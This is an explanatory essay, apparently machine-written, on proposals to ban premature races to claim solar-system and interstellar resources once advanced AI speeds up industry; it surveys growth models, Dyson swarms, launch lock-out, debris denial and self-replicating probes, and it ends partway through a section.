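# Prohibiting premature races to settle and claim cosmic resources after advanced AI

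## What a ban on early cosmic expansion would do

An expansion ban would temporarily prohibit sending spacecraft beyond an agreed limit to settle or claim resources, until governments had agreed who may claim what. Some writers on the long-term future propose one because they expect advanced AI to make large-scale space industry cheap, perhaps within decades, and because whoever begins large-scale expansion first might keep most of what civilisation can ever reach. That first mover could be a state, a company, a smaller group or an AI system. A ban would remove the incentive to rush while everyone else still had bargaining power.

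A ban would displace the rule of first possession, under which whoever first takes or occupies an unowned thing owns it. Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, was already talking in those terms in August 2025, when he said of the Moon's ice: "We want to get there first and claim that for America." Nelson and Schuman (2026) quote the remark in *Return to the Moon* and observe that any such claim appears to conflict with the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space. The case for a ban concerns resources far larger than lunar ice, and it depends on their coming within reach much sooner than most people expect.

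### How AI could bring expansion forward

Launch prices have fallen over four decades from roughly $50,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, according to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Space governance*. With cheap rockets alone, asteroid industry would still develop slowly. The urgency comes from a two-step argument about AI, first about research and then about factories, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025).

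The world's supply of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. The research effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because more chips and better algorithms together increase the effective computation used to train new models more than tenfold, while the computation available for running finished models grows 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share. Once AI systems can collectively do as much research as all human researchers, total effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result a technology explosion.

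Extra effort does not buy progress in proportion, because the easy discoveries go first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard growth equation:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, α is a constant, and the exponents, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, come from historical estimates. With 4% more researchers each year, productivity growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Fitting a century of progress at that pace into ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. In the paper's cautious scenario, where training runs stop getting bigger, AI research effort rises about ten-million-fold.

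That margin looks enormous, but some of it is uncertain. Laboratory work, drug trials and pilot plants do not speed up just because AI makes thinking abundant. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times more effort, which their scenario easily supplies. But they concede in a footnote that a different equation, in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do in parallel, gives only a little more than the tenfold speed-up they need. With that equation, they write, the case "no longer seems clear". They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

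The industrial step needs less new science. Today the supply of workers limits industrial growth, because a second factory is no use without a second workforce. If AI can control dextrous robots well enough to do nearly all skilled manual work, that limit disappears, and robots and factories can build more robots and factories in what is called the industrial explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months.

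A newer estimate, based on more conservative assumptions, gives a similar rate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast such an economy could copy itself if it also built its own workers. Output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The first doubling of overall production would take several years, though, because robots and automated factories barely exist yet. Binder also thought in August 2026 that AI was still not close to AGI, even though it was proving long-open mathematical results and most researchers at the leading AI companies had stopped writing their own code.

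Heat is one reason a growing economy would expand into space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants on Earth produced half as much power as the planet receives from sunlight, it would warm by tens of degrees. An economy that kept doubling would reach that limit long before it used up the available minerals, and there is vastly more energy and material in space.

### Two races with different prizes

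Arguments about early expansion often treat two contests as one. The nearer contest is for the Sun's energy and the solar system's material. The usual example is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that orbit the Sun and capture a sizeable share of its output. The collectors don't need to surround the Sun, and even a small fraction of a swarm would dwarf everything on Earth, as the approximate figures below show.

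| | Power | Multiple of human use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 2×10^13 W | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7×10^17 W | 8,500 | 13 |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8×10^26 W | 19 trillion | 44 |

Earth therefore intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give "two-billionths", which is roughly four times too high.) The last column shows why people who take the industrial explosion seriously talk about decades rather than millennia. If energy use doubled every year, the rate Binder gives for output, it would match all the sunlight reaching Earth after 13 years and the Sun's whole output after 44. But Binder's rate is for industry on the ground, and nobody has shown that industry in orbit could sustain it.

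This is a race because energy on such a scale could determine who holds power among people now alive. Capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would multiply human energy use by more than a billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country or company that did so alone could come to dominate the rest without military action and without making anyone else poorer in absolute terms.

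The more distant race is for other stars and galaxies, and it would rely on self-replicating probes. These are uncrewed craft that build copies of themselves, and then industry, from material at their destination. 80,000 Hours compare such a probe to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns. Engineers cannot build one today, and Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), which uses the older name "von Neumann probe", describes it as far beyond present capabilities. Self-replication breaks no law of physics, since living cells already do it.

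The resources at stake are much larger. The Galaxy holds on the order of 100 billion stars. The reachable universe extends beyond it to all the galaxies that a craft leaving now, travelling slower than light, could still reach despite cosmic expansion. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion of these galaxies, so about 10^21 stars in all. At 99% of the speed of light, probes would reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years.

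Whoever won the race for the Sun would need only a tiny share of its energy to race for the stars. A one-kilogram probe moving at 99% of the speed of light carries about 5.5×10^17 joules of kinetic energy, which is as much energy as humanity uses in seven or eight hours. Launching ten billion of them, one for each reachable galaxy, would take all the energy today's civilisation would use in nearly nine million years, but the Sun emits that much in about 14 seconds. These are minimum figures that exclude losses in the launcher and fuel for slowing down on arrival, but even a thousand times more energy would be only about four hours of the Sun's output.

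The contests also differ in how long others can interfere. Rivals inside the solar system stay close enough to watch one another, protest, retaliate or join in. A probe that has left at close to the speed of light is nearly impossible to catch, so any rule about it has to be enforced before launch.

William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The feature can still change after lock-in, as in a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. MacAskill acknowledges that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary lasting influence. One of his main examples is the initial distribution of star systems, because owners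 who could easily defend their stars might keep them indefinitely.

People who agree about all these dangers disagree about which race to worry about. Jordan Stone, a visiting scholar at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that the holder of even a primitive Dyson swarm could deny interstellar travel to everyone else. Stone guesses that events on Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%, so competition for other stars will settle almost nothing. Caleb Peppiatt, whose book *The Case Against The Stars* appeared in 2026, would restrain effectively irreversible steps such as launching self-replicating probes, but not settlement within the solar system, because institutions may be able to govern it more reliably.

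A ban that protects the Sun has to restrict mining and power generation that companies want for ordinary commercial reasons. Drawing the limit at the edge of the solar system leaves that industry alone, but the ban may then depend on the good behaviour of whoever has already gained control of the Sun.

### The proposal and its supporters

The ban would stop anyone from unilaterally sending craft past an agreed limit to settle space or claim resources. It would last until an international agreement established who may claim what.

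MacAskill argues for delay in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), suggesting measures from outright bans to informal norms. He reasons that humanity does not yet know how it should use space resources and ought to keep its options open until it does. In a shorter piece, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he wants states to interpret existing law so that "seizers keepers" grabs are clearly illegal. He warns that he has not vetted his ideas deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

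Other writers come close to the proposal without endorsing it. Peppiatt would lift restraint only after a demonstration that robust safeguards against suffering exist, so an agreement on property would not be enough. Stone wants to prevent a single actor from seizing the Sun but does not currently advocate thwarting space activities. 80,000 Hours takes the danger of a rush seriously but doubts that delay is the best answer, because a substantial delay may need more multilateral agreement than anyone can get. It sees more promise in deciding early how to allocate property and resolve disputes.

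No state is known to have adopted an expansion ban. According to Forethought, the relevant parties were not seriously discussing such proposals in August 2025, presumably because they thought very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years was extremely unlikely. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have instead passed laws that favour private rights in space resources.

### What a designer has to decide

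Anyone drafting or evaluating an expansion ban faces the questions below. The first two come first because most of the case for a ban fails if the answer to both is no.

1. Would a lead inside the solar system be decisive, or could rivals catch up?
2. Could the first interstellar probes take the reachable universe and then hold it? Much turns on defence-dominance, a condition in which holding territory is much cheaper than taking it.
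3. What would delay cost, and what would it buy? Some hope it would buy a long reflection, a proposed period of moral and political deliberation before humanity takes irreversible steps on a cosmic scale.
4. How much does existing space law already forbid?
5. Can states share ownership of a place none of them holds? They have tried with the deep seabed and the Moon, under the principle of the common heritage of mankind: no one may own the area, and an international regime shares out its benefits.
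6. Which rules about claims speed up a race? Colonial Africa offers a warning about effective occupation, which recognises a territorial claim only if the claimant exercises authority on the ground.
7. Where does permitted space industry stop and prohibited expansion begin?
8. Who verifies and upholds the ban before anything launches? This enforcer could be a human institution or one that AI systems run, and it would need enough power to stop a first mover without becoming one.
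9. Does a ban do better than open competition, or than prior division, an agreement on who gets which share of space resources before anyone goes to take them?
10. What would count as having settled the claims, and who gets to say so? Without a workable answer, a temporary ban could become permanent by default, which would be a lock-in of its own.

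## Judging whether a lead inside the solar system would be decisive

Whoever industrialises space first would probably grow richer than everyone else, but a decisive lead requires much more than greater wealth. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as complete domination without effective opposition. A first mover might gain this advantage by outgrowing its rivals, or by keeping them out of space until it had outgrown them.

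### How collectors make more collectors

In Jordan Stone's version of the growth argument, a company sends mining robots and a first batch of solar collectors to an asteroid. The collectors power the digging and refining, the refined material becomes more collectors, and those power faster mining. Hardly any of the added hardware has to come from Earth, so the initial investment can be tiny compared with what grows from it.

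Stone takes the timing from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who also calculated what it would take to launch probes to other galaxies. In their plan, machines dismantle Mercury over 31 years and extract 99% of the material in the last four. The total extracted must grow a hundredfold in those four years, doubling about every seven months. For the first 27 years, the project would look like a failure or a small mining business.

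These dates are uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg left out the cost of refining material and building infrastructure, and they allowed five years to construct each collector. Stone calls those five years "essentially the doubling time", which cannot be right, since a hundredfold increase would then take 33 years. Stone has reworked the model using asteroids instead of Mercury and expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years, but this version is unpublished, and Stone describes the range as a subjective opinion.

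One of Stone's energy figures also looks wrong. Stone writes that 0.1% of a full Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8×10^23 watts, which is 19 billion times human energy use and 2.2 million times the sunlight reaching Earth. The swarm would generate 700 million times human use only if its collectors wasted more than 96% of the light. At 20% efficiency, it would generate nearly 4 billion times human use. Stone's argument holds at any of these multiples.

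The longer a rival waits, the more it must spend to catch up. In Stone's model, the collector area grows to about 80 times its original size in four years and 150 times in five. Suppose one company starts with $500 million and a rival notices four years later. To match the company's collectors immediately, the rival would have to spend 80 times as much, or $40 billion. A year later it would need $75 billion, which is what SpaceX raised in its 2026 flotation, according to Stone and colleagues. Governments and large companies can find that kind of money. Stone worries more that nobody could build and launch so much hardware in time.

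### What a one-year head start is worth

If two actors grow at the same steady rate, the leader's size relative to the follower is 2^(head start / doubling time). This ratio stays fixed while both keep growing. The last column below assumes that they draw on the same stock of material until it runs out and that neither takes anything from the other.

| Doubling time | Leader's size relative to a rival one year behind | Leader's final share |
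|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 77% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

A year's lead secures nearly all of the solar system's material only if industry doubles every few weeks. At one doubling a year, which is Binder's estimate for industry on the ground, the follower still gets a third. That would be a poor result for the follower, but it would not leave the follower helpless.

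The ratio between leader and rival changes if their growth rates differ. If the leader doubles every twelve months and a rival starts a year late but doubles every nine, the rival catches up four years after the leader began, when both have doubled four times. This is plausible because late starters can copy designs that already work. Stone's figures suggest that a lead can also shrink when growth slows. At the pace of the first four years, the collectors' area would reach about 240 times the original by the fifth year, but Stone's figure is 150. A rival one year behind would then have 80 times the original area, so the leader would have 1.9 times as much as the rival, rather than the 3 times that steady growth would have given.

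Stone nevertheless expects the leader to have about five times the follower's energy near the end of construction, which might be enough to destroy the follower with lasers or missiles, though Stone admits that it is unclear exactly how. With a seven-month doubling time, a fivefold gap requires a head start of about 16 months. The follower could also attack, because anyone who builds closer to the Sun can shade a rival's collectors. Stone thinks this would start a race towards closer orbits, until the collectors could no longer shed heat or began to melt, and that the actor with the best design might win.

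Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who commented on Stone's post as kokotajlod, thinks growth could be much faster than Stone assumes, which would make a long head start unlikely. A colony weighing a million tonnes would need about 47 doublings to reach the mass of Mercury. At one doubling a month, that would take about four years, ignoring the problem of shedding heat. Kokotajlo writes that a year's gap would be decisive at such speeds, "which is why there won't be such a gap". Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and every faction with the technology would start at once for fear of falling behind.

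That is a good reply if rivals choose to wait, but a weaker one if they want to start and have no rockets.

Stone answers that a weaker power could put all its resources into space while stronger ones were busy growing or fighting on Earth. It might already own mining equipment there, or accept economic losses that others would refuse. It might also begin in secret, though Stone is only about 20% sure that anyone could do this, and not for long. Another commenter thinks even 20% is too high, because most of the necessary technology does not exist and developing it would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which is hard to hide. The same commenter doubts that one actor could dominate permanently while struggling to send power and data across interplanetary distances and to protect its machines from radiation.

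### Would Earth decide the matter first?

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, suggests that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that one actor would gain a decisive advantage before anyone needed to go to space. Energy use could rise about 4,000-fold, or 12 doublings, before it equalled half the sunlight reaching the planet, though in practice waste heat would limit growth sooner.

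Room to grow does not by itself widen a lead, because the ratio between two economies growing at the same steady rate stays constant. Davidson has argued that an actor who begins with over half the world's resources, and doesn't trade with the rest, could take a growing share of world output. The argument relies on super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the last, a leader with a one-year head start is twice the follower's size when the follower begins and more than eight times its size three years later.

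In reply, Jordan Stone agreed that the danger in space is much the same, namely that one actor could outgrow the rest of the world, but suggested that space might add its own first-mover advantages. Stone is open to the possibility that the contest for the Sun matters very little.

But the two contests may overlap. Stone and colleagues estimate that some Earth orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground does, so industry could start moving to orbit well before Earth fills up. Data centres could be an early reason to move, but they depend on SpaceX's large Starship rocket cutting launch costs to about $100 a kilogram or less, as Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss in Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*. In late 2026, even after SpaceX had caught a returning Starship upper stage, Aviation Week editors were still discussing a shortage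 of launch capacity in *The Space Launch Bottleneck*.

If Davidson is right, an expansion ban that applies only beyond the atmosphere would come too late to prevent domination. It would still matter if Earth produced two or three roughly equal powers, since expanding into space could then put one of them ahead.

### Could debris seal off space?

A first mover would not need to grow faster than its rivals if it could stop them from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines the crudest method, filling low orbits with debris. The essay estimates the danger to a departing rocket as

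expected fatal collisions = n × σ × v × T

where n is the number of lethal fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the fragments' speed relative to the rocket and T is the time it spends among them. At present about 10^−11 lethal fragments cross each square metre per second. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres that takes 500 seconds to pass through should suffer 5×10^−7 fatal collisions, or one in every two million launches. Satellites face far more danger because they stay in orbit for years.

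Accidents would probably not stop people from leaving Earth. In Kessler syndrome, collisions in orbit create fragments that cause further collisions, which would badly hurt satellite operators. But even if this made passing through orbit 500,000 times more dangerous, each launch would suffer 0.25 fatal collisions on average. The chance of avoiding all of them would be e^−0.25, or 78%, so getting a given number of craft through would take about 28% more launches.

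Deliberate debris is more effective because the attacker can choose the size of the fragments. Forethought considers pellets about a millimetre across, each of them fatal on impact, and finds that every kilogram adds 1.7×10^−7 expected collisions per launch. At ten expected collisions per launch, an even chance of getting one craft through would take about 15,000 launches. By Forethought's equation, reaching that collision rate requires about 58,000 tonnes of debris, which would fill nearly 400 Starships and cost roughly $58 billion. Forethought itself gives 6,000 tonnes, about 40 Starships and $6 billion, because it made an error converting from kilograms. For comparison, the world put some 2,000 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2024.

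Forethought expects an attacker's real requirement to be 10 to 1,000 times larger than even the corrected figures, since many impacts do little harm. Rockets could also carry shields with a thin outer sheet that shatters a fast fragment before it reaches the wall behind. They lack tough shielding today because collisions are so rare, according to *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, a shorter treatment of the question.

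Such an attack would be at least as hard politically. An attacker who wanted space for itself would first have to send out a self-sufficient industrial base, then launch hundreds of loads of pellets in view of every other government. Rivals could bomb the launch sites or send up their own craft before the route closed. An attacker strong enough to prevent these responses could have taken over on Earth without the debris.

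Launching debris from the Moon would make retaliation harder and take much less energy than launching it from Earth. But to settle into low orbit, lunar dust thrown towards Earth would have to brake against the upper atmosphere over 10 to 20 passes, which takes three to six months, and most of it would probably burn up or stay in the wrong orbit. In the comments on *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, the author concluded that deliberate debris was "much less of a big deal" than it had first seemed, but added that better ways of blocking launches might exist.

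### Launch dominance and interceptors

In an October 2026 paper, Stone and colleagues look for those better ways. In the milder option, which they call soft lock-out, the first mover fills useful orbits with data centres or takes the best sites on the Moon, so later arrivals have to pay more. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a project of about $1 trillion. An increase of 5–7% wouldn't deter anyone who wanted a share of the solar system.

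Hard lock-out means using force to keep rivals out of space, with interceptors in orbit that would destroy their rockets as they climbed. A system to attempt this against today's fixed launch sites would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford it, since it is already pursuing a similar system, the Golden Dome missile defence, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over the same period. Stone and colleagues know of no earlier attempt to estimate the cost of locking rivals out of space.

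FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea of orbiting interceptors to Brilliant Pebbles, an American design of the 1980s. The design's critics and supporters argued over how many satellites it needed and how to launch them. An interceptor in low orbit passes over a given missile launch site only briefly, so keeping one within reach at all times takes a large fleet. Cheap launches ease that problem, but Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the current programme in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

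Their verdict on missile defence applies only partly to lock-out. A missile shield fails if a few warheads get through, whereas a blockade can let a few cargo rockets pass if the rival needs thousands. Self-replication removes that tolerance early on, because the rival needs only a few loads to start. Stone's $500 million start, even if all of it went on launches at $1,000 a kilogram, would put only 500 tonnes into orbit, or about four Starship loads, and a blockade would have to stop nearly all of them. Four years later, the $40 billion needed to catch up would buy some 270 loads, so the leader could miss a few.

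Launch capacity may make this kind of force unnecessary. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode from November, Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. If the United States could then fly those 270 loads in one year, everyone else combined would need 99 years at their existing capacity. Kokotajlo's argument leaves out this gap, which would prevent rivals from starting at once even if they wanted to. The gap may not last, because an economy of robots that build factories can also build rocket factories. David's *Space Launch* (2026) reports that the US government wants more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030.

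The first mover might be a company rather than the American state. SpaceX made over 95% of US launches in 2024, and *New PPI Report Warns that the U.S. Rocket Launch Market is Heading…* (Guenther, 2025) treats this concentration as a threat to national security. A ban that applied to governments but not to their launch companies would not cover the actor best placed to break it.

Parrack and Davidson also consider whether the United States could use its lead to "pull up the ladder" by shooting down rivals' rockets with interceptors. Rivals might jam or hack the interceptors, blind or damage them with ground-based lasers, or strike American launch sites. Stone and colleagues add that rivals could launch rockets faster than the interceptors could hit them, or threaten war on Earth. A nuclear power about to lose access to space for good would have strong reasons to make that threat. The threat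 would be less credible if the interceptors could also stop nuclear missiles. The podcast discusses whether dominance in space could break deterrence altogether.

Parrack expects the United States to build the capability and hold back from using it. That may be right, but a later government could reverse that policy in far less time than rivals would need to build a launch industry. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary announced that the country already had "on-orbit space control weapons", without saying what kind or how many. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that a war in space would be one of attrition, decided more by staying power than by a surprise first strike. If so, a blockade would be hard to win quickly, but a long contest of replacing lost satellites would favour whoever had 99% of the rockets.

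Stone and colleagues, the group that has studied the question most closely, think rivals could probably catch up with a leader in space. They give 85% to a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still close, about 10% to a baseline in which power in space mirrors power on Earth, and 5% to hard lock-out that produces a decisive advantage. These figures are judgements, and the group says there are plausible routes to dominance through space other than lock-out.

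A follower has to start soon to catch up, since in Stone's example the effort required grows 80-fold in four years. It also needs rockets when it starts. A ban that covered only craft leaving the solar system would not give it early warning or a way into orbit. For that reason, Forethought suggests that launch dominance could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. China might be ahead in industry on Earth and the United States in access to space, so each would have something the other wanted.

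## Judging whether the first interstellar probes could take and hold the reachable universe

Suppose one actor comes out of the contest for the Sun with spare energy and uses it to launch probes to other stars. To shut everyone else out of the reachable universe, its probes would have to reach nearly all of it first, and whatever they built there would have to withstand anyone who came later. The best-known calculation on the subject shows that the owner of a Dyson swarm would have enough energy for the launches, but not that the first probes to leave would be the first to arrive.

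### Sending probes to every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen other civilisations in so large and old a universe. If humans could foreseeably spread between galaxies, older civilisations in millions of other galaxies have had time to reach us. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task, and they work out what known physics allows.

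The power comes from the Dyson swarm that machines build out of Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the energy goes into launching material off the planet, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram, and half of Mercury's mass is usable for collectors. Spread over a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit, that half comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, though mirrors could be far thinner.

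Each probe carries a replicator, the part that lands and builds. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, by analogy with nature, where the smallest acorns weigh about a gram. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator Robert Freitas designed in 1980 that would take 500 years to copy itself.

The launchers stay at home, so a probe needs no fuel to speed up. It does need fuel to stop, and the relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

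change in speed = c × tanh[(I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass of the replicator, and I/c measures how much push the engine gets from its fuel. The paper uses I/c values of about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. The mass before braking grows exponentially with the speed the rocket must lose. A fission rocket needs 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light, but about one and a half times the mass of Jupiter to stop it from 99%. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each engine to a speed it can brake from.

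| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Probe mass at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to power all launches | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Same, with 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

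The times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that the launchers waste half of that power. The six hours in the title is the time for the fusion case, the slowest of the three. In a fourth version, probes sent to the most distant galaxies need no rockets, because cosmic expansion would slow them on the way. These probes weigh a kilogram each, and powering their launches takes 24 minutes.

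The probes could be launched before the swarm was complete, since 0.07% of a swarm would produce as much energy in a year as a full swarm would in six hours. Taking Mercury apart would require at least 1.8×10^30 joules, more than the 1.4×10^30 joules needed to launch all the probes in the fusion case.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Launch energy rises in proportion to the payload, so the 30-gram figure matters a great deal. With a one-tonne replicator, the time needed to power the launches would rise from half an hour to about two years with fission, and from six hours to about 23 years with fusion. The title's six hours would no longer apply, but the conclusion still stands, because a patient actor could power the launches even with replicators much closer to machines that engineers know how to design.

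Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as their most vulnerable assumptions. They assume the fission rocket burns 90% of its fuel, and note that current reactor designs could exceed 50%. At 50%, by their own equation, the probe's mass rises about a hundredfold to some 3,500 tonnes, and the time needed for launching rises from half an hour to two days. They also assume the rocket can feed its own structure into the engine as it brakes, so that 35 tonnes of machinery and fuel shrink to 30 grams. They should have been more skeptical that an engine could keep working while it consumes itself.

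Dust limits how far a probe can go. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes to send for one expected arrival is

R = exp(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section (one square centimetre when packed for the voyage) and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies R comes to 30.7, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40 to guarantee an arrival. Forty probes with a 1-in-31 chance each don't guarantee one. They give odds of about 73%, and 99% would take around 140 probes, which is still affordable.

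If the dust were ten times as dense, R for the furthest galaxies would rise to about 700 trillion. Forty probes per galaxy would then be enough only out to about a tenth of the distance to them, a range containing roughly a thousandth of the galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg are more pessimistic and write that travel beyond our own small group of galaxies would become problematic.

The Milky Way contains much more dust than the space between galaxies, so direct intergalactic launches from the Sun may be impossible. The paper proposes setting up staging points a few kiloparsecs away, roughly 10,000 light years. The delay is negligible on a cosmic scale but matters a lot for a race, because rivals on Earth would have more than 10,000 years to launch something better before the first intergalactic probe left its staging point.

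Two further requirements get little attention. A probe to the furthest galaxies must lie dormant for billions of years and then work on arrival. A magnetic launcher that accelerates probes at a million times Earth's gravity needs a barrel about six million kilometres long, 16 times the distance to the Moon, to bring them to 80% of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that laser or particle beams could push the probes without a barrel.

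### Filling the Galaxy in stages

Most earlier work assumed that probes would travel from star to star, building more probes at each stop. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) collects estimates from 1975 to 1981 of how long it would take to fill the Galaxy this way. They range from 4 million to 300 million years.

Fast ships are not essential. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, assumes 1% of light speed and probes of about ten million tonnes, fuel included. The edge of the explored region advances at

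front speed = hop length ÷ (building time + hop length ÷ probe speed)

If probes travel 100 light years between stops and spend 1,000 years building at each one, the settlement front moves at 0.91% of the speed of light and crosses the Galaxy in about 11 million years.

Barlow's formula also shows that faster engines bring diminishing returns. Raising the probes' speed 50-fold, to half the speed of light, makes the front only nine times faster, because the probes then spend most of their time building. A rival with equally fast ships that cut building time from 1,000 years to 100 would advance four times as fast, so it could overtake probes that launched earlier.

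People disagree about how soon anyone could build such machines. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) calls self-replication a near-term capability. He thinks it may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which he says could be practical within half a century. Ellery works at a university centre for self-replication research and relies heavily on his own earlier papers. He also doubts that AI built on language models could run a probe, because it lacks experience of acting in the physical world. He prefers systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

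### Why an early start is not enough

Ellery expects the first mover to occupy the Galaxy without competition. Armstrong and Sandberg find that older civilisations have a large first-mover advantage over younger ones. Barlow describes a "galactic hegemony" in which the first explorers control the growth of any civilisation that arises later, but this requires civilisations to arise at least ten million years apart. An expansion ban, however, is meant for rivals on the same planet, whose launches might be only a few years apart.

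Over such short gaps, speed matters more than the starting date. Let the first probe travel at speed v₁ and a chaser leave h years later at a higher speed v₂. The chaser draws level when both have covered the same distance, so v₁t = v₂(t − h), which gives

t = v₂h ÷ (v₂ − v₁)

years after the first launch.

| First probe | Chaser | Head start | Chaser draws level after | Distance from the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
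| 0.5c | 0.8c | 10 years | 27 years | 13 light years |
| 0.8c | 0.99c | 10 years | 52 years | 42 light years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 1 year | 111 years | 110 light years |

The early starter reaches a few dozen stars before the chaser does in the first case, and perhaps 20,000 in the last, judging by Barlow's figure of 15,000 stars within 100 light years. The Galaxy has on the order of 100 billion stars.

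The head start counts for even less between galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed could leave 22,000 years after one travelling at 99% and still arrive first. A faster rival could also reach more galaxies. At 99% of light speed it could reach 4.13 billion, 97% of which a first mover at 50% could never reach.

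A lead lasts only if the first probes travel so close to the speed of light that later ones can't go appreciably faster. To protect a one-year head start all the way to Andromeda, the first probes would need to travel at about 0.9999996c. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket equation, an antimatter probe built for that speed would weigh about 24 tonnes, compared with 3.2 kilograms for a slower one, and grains 180 times lighter than those that could destroy the slower probe could destroy it.

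A fast probe is nearly impossible to catch, as noted earlier, so rivals probably couldn't stop it. But they can send their own probes to the same places and get there sooner, even without knowing where the first ones went. Armstrong and Sandberg's case of a small group fleeing to the edge of the reachable universe is different, because the group needs only one refuge and its pursuers would have to guess which.

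Overtaking earlier probes takes energy. With the antimatter design, launching a probe at 0.999c takes about 27 times as much energy as launching one at 0.99c. Even a single fusion probe, including launcher losses, would take nearly three years of humanity's present energy use. A first mover who controlled the Sun could deny rivals that energy or send a second, faster wave. Its lead would then come from controlling the Sun, and the date of its first launch would hardly matter.

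### Why a star might stay with its first owner

William MacAskill's essay on persistence for Forethought suggests that those who have settled a region of space could have a permanent advantage over attackers, particularly once civilisation has discovered nearly all possible technology and no new weapon can overcome their defences. In the past, conquest kept redistributing territory. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways round them.

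Owners who could hold their stars indefinitely might still trade them or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups with the most power when settlement began would keep that power. An auction would favour whoever was richest then, and even a principled allocation could entrench a mistaken principle. Owners might also live indefinitely or design successors who share their values, so death and heirs with different values would no longer bring change.

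MacAskill claims only that permanent defence-dominance is plausible, and doesn't say whether it would be good. It would protect small owners as well as large ones, so it could equally preserve a balance of power or an empire.

### How distance helps the defender

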